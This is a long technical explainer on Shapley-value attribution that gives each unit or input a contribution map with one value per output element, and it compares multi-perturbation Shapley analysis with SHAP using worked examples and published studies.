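# Contribution maps with one value per output element, compared with SHAP and other input attribution

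## What does it mean to give every output element its own contribution?

In machine learning, attribution means dividing the credit for a model's output among the things that went into producing it. Most attribution methods give each of those things a single score. Some give each one a contribution map, which is an array of scores with the same shape as the output. The map has one value for every pixel of a generated image, every time step of a predicted signal or every class a classifier can choose.

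A neural network that draws faces has layers of filters, small sets of weights that each produce one pattern of activity. A researcher who wants to know what one filter added to one face would learn much more from a picture showing how much brighter or darker the filter made each pixel than from a single score. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) computed such pictures, which they call Shapley Modes, for 1,987 filters over a batch of 32 generated faces. The output is an array of 32 faces, each with three colour channels, a width and a height, and every filter receives an array of the same shape.

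The obvious way to get such a picture is to switch the filter off and subtract the new face from the old one, but this can understate the filter's contribution because other filters can compensate for its loss. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an orchestra. If one string player is removed, the others usually fill the gap, yet losing the whole string section could badly damage the performance. Removing players one at a time therefore makes every string player look dispensable. Game theory provides a fairer measure that takes combinations into account.

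### The game behind the map

A player is anything that can receive credit. Here the players are filters, but elsewhere they may be input pixels or words. A coalition is a subset of the players left in place while the others are removed. The target is the quantity to explain. The value function v gives the target's value for each coalition S, so v(S) is what the network produces when only the filters in S still work. Removing a filter often means setting its activity to zero, though other replacements exist and can change the result. With every player removed, the network produces the null output, v(∅), which need not be blank because the rest of the network keeps running.

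Now start from the null output and put the players back one at a time, in some order. When player i goes back in, the target changes by some amount, which is i's marginal contribution in that order. In a different order i would join different company and the amount might differ. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, is the average over all orders:

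$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

Here n is the number of players, π runs over all n! orders, and P_i(π) is the set of players that come before i in order π. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Many orders put the same players ahead of i. Grouping those orders together gives an equivalent sum over coalitions:

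$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S\not\ni i} w_s\,\Big[v\big(S\cup\{i\}\big) - v(S)\Big], \qquad w_s = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}$$

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i, and s is the number of players in S. The weight w_s is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can be ordered in s! ways, and the remaining players can follow i in (n−1−s)! ways. "At random" therefore means that every coalition size from 0 to n−1 carries the same total weight, 1/n, so the empty coalition counts for as much as all the coalitions of any given middle size combined. For the face generator, about half of each filter's average comes from networks with more than half their filters removed. These networks may produce very poor faces, and a Shapley value mixes a filter's effect there with its effect in the nearly intact network.

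This average is the only way of sharing credit that satisfies four properties. Efficiency (also called completeness) requires the contributions to add up to the full output minus the null output, as formulated for image models in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026). Symmetry gives equal credit to two players that change every coalition in the same way. The dummy-player property gives zero credit to a player whose presence never changes the target. Additivity means that when one value function is the sum of two others, each player's credit is the sum of its credits in those two.

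The list of four axioms is a later restatement. Sobolev explains in *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, that Shapley began with three axioms and that his version of efficiency also covered the dummy player. It required any group that by itself determines the value of every coalition to divide the group's full value among its members, which leaves nothing for a player outside the group. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* argues that some of the axioms fit images badly and need reformulating.

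### From one number to an array

In both formulas, v(S) can be an array instead of a number, because the calculation needs only subtraction and averaging, which work element by element on arrays of the same shape. An invented example, small enough to do by hand, has two filters, A and B, and an image of two pixels. The entries are brightness values.

| Filters left in place | Left pixel | Right pixel |
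|---|---|---|
| None (the null output) | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 30 | 10 |
| B only | 10 | 40 |
| A and B | 50 | 20 |

If A goes back first, it adds (20, 0). If it goes back after B, it adds (40, −20). A's contribution map is the average of the two, (30, −10). The same steps give B the map (10, 20). The two maps sum to (40, 10), the full output minus the null output. A's map has a negative entry because A darkens the right-hand pixel when B is already there.

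Suppose the target were total brightness instead. A would then get 20 and B would get 30, and the order would make no difference, because the interaction at the left pixel cancels the one at the right. Those two totals are also the sums of the two maps. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) proves that the Shapley values for any weighted sum of the outputs are the same weighted sum of the per-output values. This rule does not extend to nonlinear targets. If the target is the brightness of whichever pixel is brighter, A gets 15 and B gets 25, although the largest entry in A's map (30) exceeds the largest in B's (20). A full map is therefore enough to compute the Shapley values for any linear summary of the output, but for a nonlinear one, such as classification accuracy, an analyst has to go back to the output each coalition produced.

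In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove that if all four axioms hold for the array itself, credit must be shared pixel by pixel, so a filter's credit at one pixel cannot depend on what happens at the pixels around it. A simple game shows why. In this game, a fixed array c appears once every member of some group T is present, and nothing appears before that. Players outside T are dummies and receive zero. Members of T are interchangeable, so they receive equal arrays, and by efficiency each array must be c divided by the size of T. Each player's credit at a pixel therefore depends only on the value of c at that pixel. Every array-valued game is a sum of games like this one, so additivity extends the result to all of them.

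A contribution map for an image with m elements amounts to m separate Shapley calculations that share the same runs of the network. If a filter's map looks like a pair of eyes, that is because adding or removing the filter changed the pixels around the eyes together. The method does not connect those pixels. Biccari and colleagues call their result conditional, since a rule that gives up one of the axioms may mix outputs.

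### Who receives credit, and for what

In the more familiar kind of attribution, each input pixel gets a score for the predicted class. A filter's contribution map instead credits an internal unit, and it covers the whole output rather than one number. These two choices are independent, but Dixit and colleagues treat them as one when they write that methods such as SHAP, a family of methods that apply Shapley values to model predictions, attribute importance to inputs but cannot quantify what units contribute across thousands of outputs.

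In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) classify attribution methods by whether they credit input features, training data or internal components. They argue that all three kinds of method rely on the same techniques and differ mainly in perspective, and their table of methods lists SHAP beside a method for neurons as two uses of the Shapley value. Their definitions give each credited item a score, however, and they do not classify methods by whether a contribution is one number or a whole array.

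That choice can change the answer a great deal, as Fakhar and colleagues show with their orchestra example. One can ask how much each musician added to the quality of the performance, or which part of the piece each musician supplied. A cellist who plays an outstanding short solo and otherwise plays the same part as her neighbours may get a mediocre score on the first question, but a value for every moment of the piece would show her solo.

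Published methods cover all four combinations. In *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), the players are the pixels of a photograph and the target is one logit, the raw score a classifier gives a class before converting scores to probabilities. The class stays the same for every coalition, even if the classifier would label the masked image differently. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) also has a single number as its target but assigns credit to filters. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the 30 highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3, an image classifier, its accuracy collapsed. Biccari and colleagues credit inputs for several outputs. Their model predicts a person's age, sex and metabolic risk from 75 blood and clinical measurements, and each measurement receives three values, one per output.

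In the remaining case, which includes Shapley Modes, each unit is credited for its contribution to every output element. Shapley Modes use multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), which estimates Shapley values by disabling many combinations of units. MSA is older than contribution maps. *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* introduced it to measure what the elements of a network contribute to its function, and *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* later applied it to neurons and connections, with overall performance as the target. Contribution maps keep the network's units as the players but use each output element as a target instead of overall performance.

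| Who receives credit | Target: one number | Target: every output element |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | Pixels credited for one class logit (*Seeing Through Distractions*) | Clinical measurements credited for age, sex and metabolic risk (Biccari and colleagues) |
| Internal units | Filters credited for a classifier's performance (Ghorbani and Zou) | Filters credited for every pixel of a face (Dixit and colleagues) |
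| Size of the result for n players and m output elements | n values | n × m values |

The clinical model yields 75 × 3 = 225 values per person. Wang and colleagues point out that in a ten-class image classifier, every pixel would have ten values, one for each class. (They treat a pixel's colour channels as a single player, a common way to reduce the number of players, n.) If the face generator's images measured 64 by 64 pixels, each face would have 12,288 elements, and 1,987 filters would produce about 24 million values per face.

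### Pictures that resemble a contribution map

Those n × m values form a grid with a row for each player and a column for each output element. Each row is a contribution map, which holds one player's contributions to all the output elements, and each column holds all the players' contributions to one output element. When the players are the pixels of a photograph, a column laid out as an image is the input heat map, or saliency map, familiar from work on image classifiers. A bright spot in a heat map marks an input pixel that raised the score of, say, "dog", while a bright spot in a filter's contribution map marks an output pixel that the filter made brighter. In a model that turns one image into another of the same size, such as a denoiser, the two maps have the same dimensions, so readers need the caption to tell them apart. But many face generators start from a short list of random numbers,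 and an input heat map for one of those would not be a picture of a face.

A third kind of picture, the activation map, records a filter's own activity while the network runs, in the dimensions of the filter's layer, before any later layer has acted on it. Fakhar and colleagues tested how much activity and contribution can differ, first by feeding 30 sine waves into a single artificial neuron. When the neuron only added the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. When the neuron also doubled the sum, the contributions doubled. When it passed the sum through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the contributions were distorted, but not in the way tanh would have distorted each wave separately. Two inputs of 1 show why. Either one alone would give tanh(1), about 0.76, but together they give tanh(2), about 0.96, so each one's Shapley value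 is only 0.48.

The same researchers then trained a small recurrent network to continue a chaotic signal and computed each node's contribution at every time step. Node 32 barely fluctuated, so its activity alone would not have shown that it mattered, but it contributed heavily to the output because later operations in the network amplified its small fluctuations. Fakhar and colleagues also note that the contributions of all the nodes sum to the network's output, and they take this as a sign that MSA allocated the credit correctly. This is weak evidence, because the marginal contributions in any single order already add up to the full output minus the null output, so the total is right even when the credit is badly divided among the nodes.

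## Does SHAP already give one value per output?

SHAP gives each input feature one value per output whenever a model has more than one output. It uses the same average over orders that produces a filter's contribution map, but with a different value function. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, made the input features the players. Removing a feature here means treating its value as unknown. For a model f, an input x and a coalition S of features, Biccari and colleagues write the value function as

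$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\big|\,X_S = x_S\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big]$$

Here X is a random input drawn from some background data, and x_S is the values that the features in S take in x. The first term is the model's expected output given only those values, and the second is its average output. For the empty coalition the two terms are equal, so v(∅) is zero, and by completeness the SHAP values of all the features add up to the difference between the prediction for x and the average prediction. The SHAP values depend on the choice of background data and on any correlation between features.

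The function f can return an array or a single number. For example, a hypothetical model has two independent features that each average zero, and two outputs, y₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁x₂. Both outputs also average zero. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, the model returns 5 and 2, and the value function is as follows.

| What the observer knows | Expected y₁ | Expected y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 |
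| x₁ = 1 | 3 | 0 |
| x₂ = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both features | 5 | 2 |

If feature 1 comes first, it adds (3, 0). If it comes second, it adds (3, 2), because the expected product stays at zero until the observer knows both features. The average is (3, 1). Feature 2 adds (2, 0) or (2, 2), so its average is (2, 1). The values for y₁ sum to 5 and those for y₂ sum to 2. The two features get equal values on y₂, even though x₂ is twice as large as x₁, because knowing only one of them doesn't change the expected product. Each feature's pair of values has the same shape as the model's output, so it is already a small contribution map whose player is an input.

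### What the software returns

The SHAP package produces the same kind of array. According to its documentation, GradientExplainer, one of several routines that estimate SHAP values, returns an array of samples by features for a model with one output, and samples by features by outputs for a model with several. DeepExplainer, a routine for neural networks, uses the same layout. For images, height, width and colour channels replace the single feature dimension. An example on SHAP's package page computes values for all ten outputs of a handwritten-digit classifier on each of four images. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so it gets 7,840 values.

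Older versions of the SHAP package returned a list with a separate array for each output. Version 0.45.0 merged the list into a single array, changing only the format, to make the values consistent with the model's outputs, according to the release notes. The package's image plot can show every output at once, as in the handwritten-digit example, but some users look at one output at a time. In *SHAP Values for Multi-Output Regression Models*, coryroyce (2021) trains a small network with 10 features and 5 outputs and adds a drop-down menu for choosing which output to plot. The summary plot covers only the first output, yet coryroyce concludes from it that three features have no influence on the model and could be dropped. That fits the artificial data, in which only 7 of the 10 features matter. With real data, dropping features on this basis would be risky, because a feature that doesn't affect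 the first output may affect another.

The package can also credit internal units. For PyTorch models, GradientExplainer accepts a model and one of its layers, and returns values for that layer's inputs. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* applies this to an image classifier. It credits the activations entering the network's 7th layer for the two highest-scoring classes for each of two photographs. A prediction is easier to explain in terms of a deeper layer than in terms of pixels because the deeper layer is closer to the output.

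GradientExplainer blends the photograph with a background image and measures how steeply the output changes with each unit's activation at that blend. It multiplies this slope by the difference between the unit's activations for the photograph and the background image, then averages the results over many blends, 200 by default. Because it doesn't switch filters off by setting them to zero, it can give a filter different credit from a method that does. The layer option also handles only one layer at a time, whereas the 1,987 filters in Dixit and colleagues' face generator sit in six layers and all belong to one game.

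Thousands of outputs also create practical difficulties. The PyTorch version expects each sample's outputs as a flat list, so a user would have to flatten a generated image first. More seriously, one gradient calculation gives the slopes for all the units in a layer but only for a single output element, so a face with 12,288 elements and 200 blends would need about 2.5 million calculations. With ablation, one run of the network with some filters off gives the whole face but covers only one coalition. GradientExplainer has an option to explain just the few highest-scoring outputs, but this suits a classifier much better than a face, which has no winning pixel.

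Dixit and colleagues write that SHAP cannot quantify the contributions of units across thousands of pixels, tokens or logits. They are right about how people usually use SHAP, since the players are usually inputs and the examples above have 2, 5 or 10 targets. But they are wrong if they mean that the method itself has this limit. The formula that Biccari and colleagues give for SHAP values with several outputs becomes the definition of a Shapley Mode if SHAP's value function is replaced with the output of a network in which only some filters work. Dixit and colleagues also give no evidence that MSA has a practical advantage, since they don't run SHAP alongside it in any of their three case studies.

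They also complain that SHAP gives "single-output attributions" and handles interactions poorly. The second complaint applies equally to MSA. In the two-feature example, each feature's 1 on y₂ is half of a joint effect, but it looks the same as a 1 produced by that feature alone. Any Shapley value has this problem, whether the players are inputs or filters. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions don't show whether two neurons depend on each other or duplicate each other's function, and they leave the analysis of pairs to a later study.

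### Why outputs cannot share credit

The complaint about single outputs is partly a matter of wording. SHAP explains each output without regard to the others, but so do Shapley Modes. Biccari and colleagues proved that any method satisfying the four Shapley axioms must do this, and the two-feature example illustrates their proof.

Its value function is the sum of three simpler games. The first has value (3, 0) whenever the observer knows feature 1, the second has value (2, 0) whenever the observer knows feature 2, and the third has value (0, 2) only when the observer knows both. Feature 2 is a dummy in the first game, so feature 1 must get all of (3, 0). Likewise, feature 2 must get all of (2, 0) in the second. The features are interchangeable in the third game, so they must split its array equally, with (0, 1) each. By additivity, each feature's total is the sum of its shares, which again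 gives (3, 1) and (2, 1), and neither column affects the other at any step.

A rule that mixes outputs must fail at one of these steps. Suppose an analyst wants to give more of the credit for y₂ to the feature that matters more overall. Summed over both outputs, feature 1 has 4 and feature 2 has 3, so the analyst could divide each output in the ratio 4 to 3. Feature 1 would get about (2.86, 1.14) and feature 2 about (2.14, 0.86). The columns still sum to 5 and 2, and a feature with no effect would still get zero. But additivity fails, because explaining y₁ with y₂ held at zero, then y₂ with y₁ held at zero, and adding the results gives the original (3, 1) and (2, 1).

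Another rule keeps additivity but breaks the dummy-player axiom. It leaves the credit for y₁ unchanged and, on y₂, moves credit from feature 2 to feature 1 equal to half the difference between their credits on y₁. Here that is half of 3 − 2, so the features get 1.5 and 0.5 on y₂ and the total stays the same. But if the model doesn't depend on feature 2 and y₁ = 3x₁, the difference is 3, so feature 2 gets −1.5 on y₂ even though it affects no output. Cruder rules, such as averaging each feature's values across the outputs, break efficiency because the columns no longer sum to the outputs.

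Giving up an axiom may be reasonable for some purposes. Biccari and colleagues mention weighted forms of efficiency and explicit preferences among outputs as possible ways to build joint explanations. Someone who cares more about metabolic risk than about age could use such a preference. The result would depend on the weights and would no longer be the unique fair division that Shapley's axioms guarantee.

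The theorem concerns only the division of credit. It does not imply that a model's outputs are unrelated, and when several outputs rely on the same hidden layers, training the model for one may well change the explanation of another. Biccari and colleagues compared explanations from a single network trained to predict age, metabolic risk and sex with explanations from three separate networks of the same design, one for each output. Their dataset had 15,931 samples, and they used 70% of them for training. Before training, they removed some strongly correlated inputs from the original 75, so each person's explanation had fewer than 225 values. They estimated SHAP values with DeepExplainer and 100 background samples.

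To measure agreement, they gave every input an importance score for each output and compared the scores from the joint network with those from the separate one. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of scores match in their proportions, and rank correlation measures how closely they match in their ranking of the inputs. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the target that the network accounts for.

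| Output | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Joint network | Separate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.987 | 0.946 | R² = 0.621 | R² = 0.653 |
| Metabolic risk | 0.995 | 0.900 | R² = 0.812 | R² = 0.817 |
| Sex | 0.974 | 0.864 | 94.9% correct | 95.0% correct |

The explanations are clearly similar, though the cosine figures somewhat overstate the similarity. A few inputs with very large scores can dominate a cosine, while a rank correlation counts every input equally, and the rank correlations are lower. Biccari and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the order of the less important inputs. The comparison also uses one score per input for the whole dataset, so it cannot show whether the two networks' explanations would match for an individual patient.

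Biccari and colleagues link the agreement to a bound they prove. If two models' predictions never differ by more than some amount, their SHAP values for the same input and background data never differ by more than twice that amount. This bound is too loose to explain similarities above 0.97. If the two networks' age predictions differed by as much as 5 years, a single input's SHAP value could differ by 10 years and still satisfy the bound. The researchers do not report how much the predictions differed.

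The joint network took 89 seconds to train, compared with 249 seconds for the three separate networks together, and peak memory was about 600 MB either way. These figures don't include computing SHAP values. The joint network was slightly less accurate on age, with an average error of 6.3 years instead of 6.1. The experiment can help someone decide whether to train one network or three, but it could not have confirmed or refuted the theorem, because SHAP divides the credit for each output separately in both cases.

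### Reading a grid of n × m values

A reader can look at three charts for a model with three outputs, but this approach is impractical for models with dense outputs, which predict something for every pixel or time step. For example, a super-resolution model might enlarge an image from 64 by 64 pixels to 256 by 256. If each input pixel is a player and each output pixel is a target, the grid for a single image has 4,096 × 65,536 entries, or about 268 million. Each column is a heat map of 4,096 values over the small image, and each row is a contribution map of 65,536 values over the large one.

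Segmentation models, which assign a class such as "road" or "sky" to every pixel, have even more outputs, because each pixel has a score for every class. Analysts usually don't need to explain every score. To find out why the model predicted road in one corner, an analyst can add up the road scores there and explain the sum. This gives the same result as computing a separate column of SHAP values for each of those scores and adding the columns. The analyst must fix the region in advance, because a region defined as whichever pixels the model currently labels as road would change from one coalition to the next, and the two results would no longer be equivalent.

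In forecasting, the outputs are future time steps. The software company Nixtla has a forecasting library that can compute attributions, by default for every step of the forecast. If a model has several outputs for each step, such as one that predicts a range of possible values, the default covers only the first. In Nixtla's example, a model uses 24 months of airline passenger numbers to predict the next 12, so the past values alone would have 24 × 12 = 288 attributions. A heat map of that size is readable and can show whether the forecast for next July relies on last July.

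Another forecasting library, Flow Forecast, applies SHAP's DeepExplainer to a window of past measurements, with one value for each measurement at each past time step. In its *Source code for flood_forecast.explain_model_output*, at least one of the calls to SHAP turns off the completeness check, which tests whether the values add up to the prediction. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the credit is right, but failing it would show that the estimate had gone wrong, and users can't see that failure when the check is off.

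In *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes*, Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026) computed a large grid of SHAP values for a network they trained on simulated weather over the Gulf Stream region. The network takes in the state of a column of air and predicts how much moisture, heat and momentum small-scale motions carry up or down at each of 22 heights. It predicts east–west and north–south momentum separately, so it has 88 outputs. The 244 inputs are 11 variables at the same 22 heights, plus surface pressure and a measure of the energy available for convection. Each sample therefore has 21,472 SHAP values, one for each pair of input and output. The researchers computed them for ten batches of 1,000 samples, about 215 million values in all.

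Ismaili and colleagues summarized the SHAP values in two ways. First, they averaged the absolute values over the samples and summed over all heights and outputs to get one total per variable. Second, they multiplied each SHAP value by the sign of the input's deviation from its mean, then averaged only over the samples, which kept a separate entry for each pair of input and output. An entry is positive if higher-than-average values of the input tend to increase the output. They arranged these entries by height, so that the diagonal of each block linked inputs to outputs at the same height.

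The largest entries were on or near the diagonal, so the network relied mostly on local conditions. But temperature at one height affected fluxes over a wide range of heights, and north–south wind near the surface strongly affected heat fluxes elsewhere in the column. A single score for temperature or a map of the average flux would have hidden this pattern. The entries describe what the network learned, and the network sometimes gets the direction of a flux wrong.

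The SHAP totals were harder to interpret. When Ismaili and colleagues added vertical velocity to the inputs and retrained the network, its R² improved by about 20% for all four fluxes, yet the SHAP total for vertical velocity was fairly small. Their explanation is that vertical velocity matters most in organised heavy precipitation, which makes up only 0.3% of the samples and so has little effect on an average over all of them. The horizontal wind gradients also improved the retrained networks but had tiny SHAP totals. For these, the researchers can only speculate that the full network relied on correlated inputs instead. The two tests also measure different things, since retraining shows how well a new network can do with or without an input, while SHAP divides up the prediction of an existing network.

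The signed average can also hide contributions. Suppose the two-feature example has a second input, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2. The outputs are −5 and 2, and the SHAP values are (−3, 1) for feature 1 and (−2, 1) for feature 2. Both features are below their means, so the signs flip and the entries become (3, −1) and (2, −1). Averaging these with the entries for the first input gives (3, 0) and (2, 0). The entries for y₂ are zero, although both features contributed to it both times. Averaging absolute values would keep the 1s but lose the direction of every effect. Ismaili and colleagues reduce the problem by making separate grids for upward and downward fluxes, which helps only if the effects that cancel belong to different directions of flux.

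Another approach keeps each feature's values together as a vector. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, draw an explanation as a path in a space with one dimension per class. The path starts at the origin and takes one step per feature, largest first. For the first input in the two-feature example, it would go from (0, 0) to (3, 1) and then to (5, 2). With more than two classes, Lin and Fukuyama project the path onto the plane that preserves most of its variation.

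They tested this on 1,500 artificial samples with ten features and three classes. Samples usually fell into class 3 when the first two features had opposite signs, whichever of the two was positive. A plot of the raw data showed no groups, but the SHAP vectors of class 3 formed two clusters, and the clusters' averaged paths took different routes to nearly the same endpoint. An analyst who looked only at the predictions would have missed the distinction. The method worked well with three classes, where the projection discards just one dimension. It would discard 86 dimensions for the 88 fluxes and nearly all dimensions for a generated face, including the arrangement of the pixels that makes a contribution map readable as a picture.

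## How is a contribution map computed for an internal unit?

An exact contribution map requires the network's output for every possible coalition. The 1,987 filters in Dixit and colleagues' face generator form about 10^598 coalitions, too many to run. MSA instead averages each unit's contribution over a random sample of the orders in which the units could be restored. The procedure has five steps.

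1. Draw a random ordering of the units.
2. Ablate every unit, usually by setting its activity to zero, and run the network to get the null output.
3. Restore the first unit in the ordering and run the network again. Subtract the previous output array from the new one, element by element, and record the difference under that unit's name.
4. Restore the second unit while the first stays in place, record the difference, and carry on until the whole network is back.
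5. Repeat with fresh orderings, then average the arrays recorded for each unit.

The network's input must stay the same across runs. If a face generator's random starting numbers changed between two runs, the difference between the outputs would include both the filter's effect and the change of face.

For example, a network might have two units with activities a = 2 and b = 1, and output an image of three pixels with brightness a, a + b and max(a, b), the larger of the two activities. Removing a unit sets its activity to zero, so the null output is (0, 0, 0) and the full output is (2, 3, 2). The two units have only two possible orderings.

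| Ordering | Change when a returns | Change when b returns |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 1, 0) |
| b, then a | (2, 2, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Average (the contribution map) | (2, 2, 1.5) | (0, 1, 0.5) |

The two maps sum to (2, 3, 2), as completeness requires. The order makes no difference at the first two pixels. At the third, either unit alone can supply a brightness of 1, so the unit restored first gets the credit for it, and averaging over the two orders splits that credit equally.

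Ablating one unit at a time gives a different result. Removing a from the full network lowers the output by (2, 2, 1), and removing b lowers it by (0, 1, 0). These add up to (2, 3, 1), which leaves out half of the third pixel's brightness because neither unit is credited with the part that both can supply. The table lists the same two arrays as the changes each unit makes when it returns last. A single ablation is therefore one of the cases that MSA averages, with a weight of only 1/1,987 in a network of 1,987 filters.

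### From animal brains to generated faces

MSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long inferred the function of a brain region from what goes wrong when it is damaged. *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* introduced the method in 2004. Researchers first applied it to a model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey and to experiments in which cooling temporarily shut down parts of cats' brains.

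Biologists can rarely test thousands of combinations of damage, so Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues trained a statistical model on the tested combinations and used it to predict the rest (*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, 2005). They had results for 21 of the 32 possible combinations of five yeast genes involved in DNA repair, and for 31 of the 256 combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons in a nematode worm. When they held out each experiment in turn and predicted it from the others, the model explained 79.6% of the variance for yeast and between 65% and 80% for the worm. They argue that the contributions are more accurate than the individual predictions because errors tend to cancel when predictions are averaged. That holds only if the predictions are not biased in one direction, and almost nine-tenths of the combinations in the worm study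 were predicted.

The worm study also gave each unit several values. The worms were moving towards four chemicals, and Kaufman and colleagues calculated how much each neuron pair contributed to the response to each chemical. The ASE pair contributed most to all four responses, while the other pairs' contributions varied by chemical. Kaufman and colleagues arranged the results in a matrix of neuron pairs and tasks, much like the grid of players and output elements behind a set of contribution maps. But the outputs were still performance scores, and there were very few of them.

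Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2006), in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, applied Shapley values to the neural networks that control evolved autonomous agents. In 2020 Ghorbani and Zou applied them to much larger networks, including Inception-v3, where they covered all 17,216 filters before the final scores. To remove a filter, they replaced its output with its average output over a set of images. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%, whereas removing 20 filters at random made no difference.

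The software that can produce whole maps predates the name Shapley Modes. The Python package msapy, which implements MSA, dates from 2021. Version 1.2.0, which piwheels' *msapy* lists under February 2023, extended the calculation to data with any number of dimensions, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of msapy*. In 2024, Fakhar and colleagues computed contributions to a time series and ended by asking what the method would show in a network that produces images. A unit might contribute a specific feature, such as a cat's ears, or something more like a general template of the whole image. Dixit and colleagues' work on generated faces follows directly from that question.

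Studies differ in whether they retrain part of the network after ablating units. Fakhar and colleagues retrained the output layer after each ablation to keep the network stable. Their value function therefore measures what the remaining units can do once the output layer has adapted to the loss. Ghorbani and Zou kept all the weights fixed, partly because retraining for every coalition would have taken far too much computation. Fixed weights are the more natural choice for a user who wants to know how a finished model produces its output, since retraining the output layer produces a slightly different model.

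### The neuron that single ablations missed

Averaging over orderings takes far more computation than removing each unit once. Fakhar and Hilgetag compared the two approaches in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022), using a network small enough to analyze in detail afterwards. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections, and an evolutionary algorithm had produced it to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. They measured each unit's contribution to this score, which is a single number, so the experiment tests averaging over orderings but not contribution maps.

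When the researchers removed one neuron at a time, two input neurons seemed to matter most and neuron 0 hardly at all. When they cut one connection at a time, the most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself, which ruined the network's play. This is odd because removing neuron 0 had cut that connection along with its 10 others and done no harm. With MSA, neuron 0 ranked first among the neurons. Its connection to itself had a high positive value, and a connection to it from input neuron −4 had a large negative value.

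Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input neuron −4 excites it, and neuron 0's connection to itself inhibits it. If only the self-connection is removed, neuron 0's output exceeds the others and the player stands still. If the connection from neuron −4 is removed too, neuron 0 no longer needs the inhibition and the network plays normally again.

A simplified version of this game shows how the signs arise. Suppose the network scores 1 when it plays normally and 0 when it freezes, and the only players are the two connections. It scores 1 with both connections, 1 with only the restraint, 0 with only the excitation and 1 with neither. Restoring the restraint adds 0 if it returns first and 1 if it returns second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Restoring the excitation adds −1 if it returns first and 0 if it returns second, so its value is −0.5. Removing one connection at a time instead gives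 1 for the restraint and 0 for the excitation, which doesn't show the harm done by the excitation.

The explanation for neuron 0 itself is less complete. Removing it takes away both connections, which have a combined value of zero in the simplified game. This explains why removing neuron 0 from the intact network did no harm, but not why it had the highest value of all 19 neurons. That value must come largely from networks in which other neurons were also missing, which the researchers' account of the wiring does not cover. The researchers describe the single-ablation results as biased, but the single ablation did correctly show that the intact network can do without neuron 0.

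Fakhar and Hilgetag also found that the misleading single-ablation ranking tended to agree with an independent measure, so checking it against that measure would have increased confidence in it. They measured how much each single ablation disturbed the correlations between neurons' activities. The neurons and connections whose removal disturbed these correlations most also tended to be the ones whose removal lowered the score most. Shapley values showed no such relationship with the disturbance.

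To find pairs of units that depend on each other, the researchers extended MSA to interactions. They treated two units as one player and calculated the pair's joint value, then subtracted the value each unit has when the other is ablated. A positive result means that the two contribute more together than separately, and a negative one means that their functions overlap. In the three-pixel example, the interaction is zero at the first two pixels. At the third, the pair is worth 2, while a alone is worth 2 and b alone is worth 1, so the interaction is −1. The array (0, 0, −1) shows the overlap, which isn't visible in the contribution maps because they split it between the two units. But each pair needs several new MSA calculations. For the 51 connections of the game network, Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the number of orderings from 1,000 to 100 to limit the computation, and they acknowledge that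 this made the estimates less certain.

### Runs and storage

One ordering of n units produces n + 1 outputs, from the null output to the full one. The first and last are the same in every ordering, so p orderings need at most p(n − 1) + 2 different runs of the network. Fakhar and colleagues give the total as n² × p, which is about n times too high. For the neurons and connections of the game network, that formula gives almost 3 million combinations, whereas Fakhar and Hilgetag report about 70,000, or 1,000 × (19 + 51). Very small networks need fewer than p(n − 1) + 2 runs because the same coalitions recur. In an example on msapy's package page, 1,000 orderings of four units require only 16 runs.

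This count doesn't depend on the output size, m, because each run produces the whole image. A larger image takes longer to generate, but that is true of any use of the model.

The runs alone can still take a long time. Dixit and colleagues also applied MSA to Mixtral, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Their calculation used 1,000 orderings and took just under nine days on one A100, a graphics processor for data centres. At roughly 13 minutes per ordering, 4,000 orderings would take more than a month on the same hardware. Each coalition's run is independent of the others, so several processors can share the work.

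Storage grows with the output because the maps hold n × m values. At four bytes per value, the maps take up 98 megabytes for one face of 64 by 64 pixels and 3.1 gigabytes for a batch of 32.

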